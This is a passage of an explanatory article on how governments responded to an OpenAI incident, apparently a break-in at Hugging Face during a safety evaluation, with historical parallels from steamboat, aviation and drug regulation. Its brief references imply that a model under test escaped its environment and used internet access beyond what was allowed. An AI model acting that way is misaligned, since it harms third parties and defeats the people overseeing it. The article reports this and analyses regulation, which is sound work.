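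California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The law requires reports only of incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, according to KQED. Officials used other powers instead. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public.

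The fines could be trivial. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the fines would total $400,000, though it could count them differently. California also wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost far more.

OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments, tightened internet access and added monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company's spokesperson also said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may well be true, but the tugboat ruling suggests it would be a poor legal defence.

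Three Mile Island is a closer parallel than road deaths, because it killed nobody at the time but still frightened the nuclear industry into creating INPO. AI developers have made individual changes and signed September's White House accord, but they have not created a body that has inspectors and an insurer's backing, as INPO does. Some people who study AI risk fear that no incident will alarm governments until developers are close to building systems they can't control. The response to the break-in is modest evidence against that fear.

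### Rules written before a disaster

American steamboats needed three laws in 33 years. The table follows Lindsey's account.

| Wreck | Law | What it required | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*, 1838, about 150 dead or missing | 1838 | Inspections and "suitable" lifeboats | The law did not define a safe boat, and local judges chose the inspectors |
| *Henry Clay*, 1852, at least 70 dead | 1852 | Approved boiler materials, pressure tests, licensed pilots and engineers | Enforcement was still local and sometimes corrupt |
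| *Sultana*, 1865, over 1,700 dead | 1871 | A national inspection service that could limit passenger numbers | Nothing that called for another overhaul |

Lindsey concludes that regulators of a new technology need technical expertise, central oversight and rules they can update. The *Henry Clay* carried two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, apparently with an inspector's approval.

Brundage and colleagues describe a similar pattern in other industries, including American aviation, where standards rose sharply after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Such histories may exaggerate the role of disasters, because the accidents that rules prevent are never recorded. Aviation also offers an exception to the pattern, since industry leaders pushed for the first federal air safety law in 1926 because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without it. Large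 meatpackers likewise came to support federal inspection in 1906, once the public had lost trust in their products and taxpayers had agreed to pay for it.

California, New York and the European Union have passed AI laws without waiting for a catastrophe, though the two American laws rely mainly on disclosure and developers' own programmes. The first US federal drug law, passed in 1906, similarly required honest labels but no proof that a medicine was safe. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress made companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.
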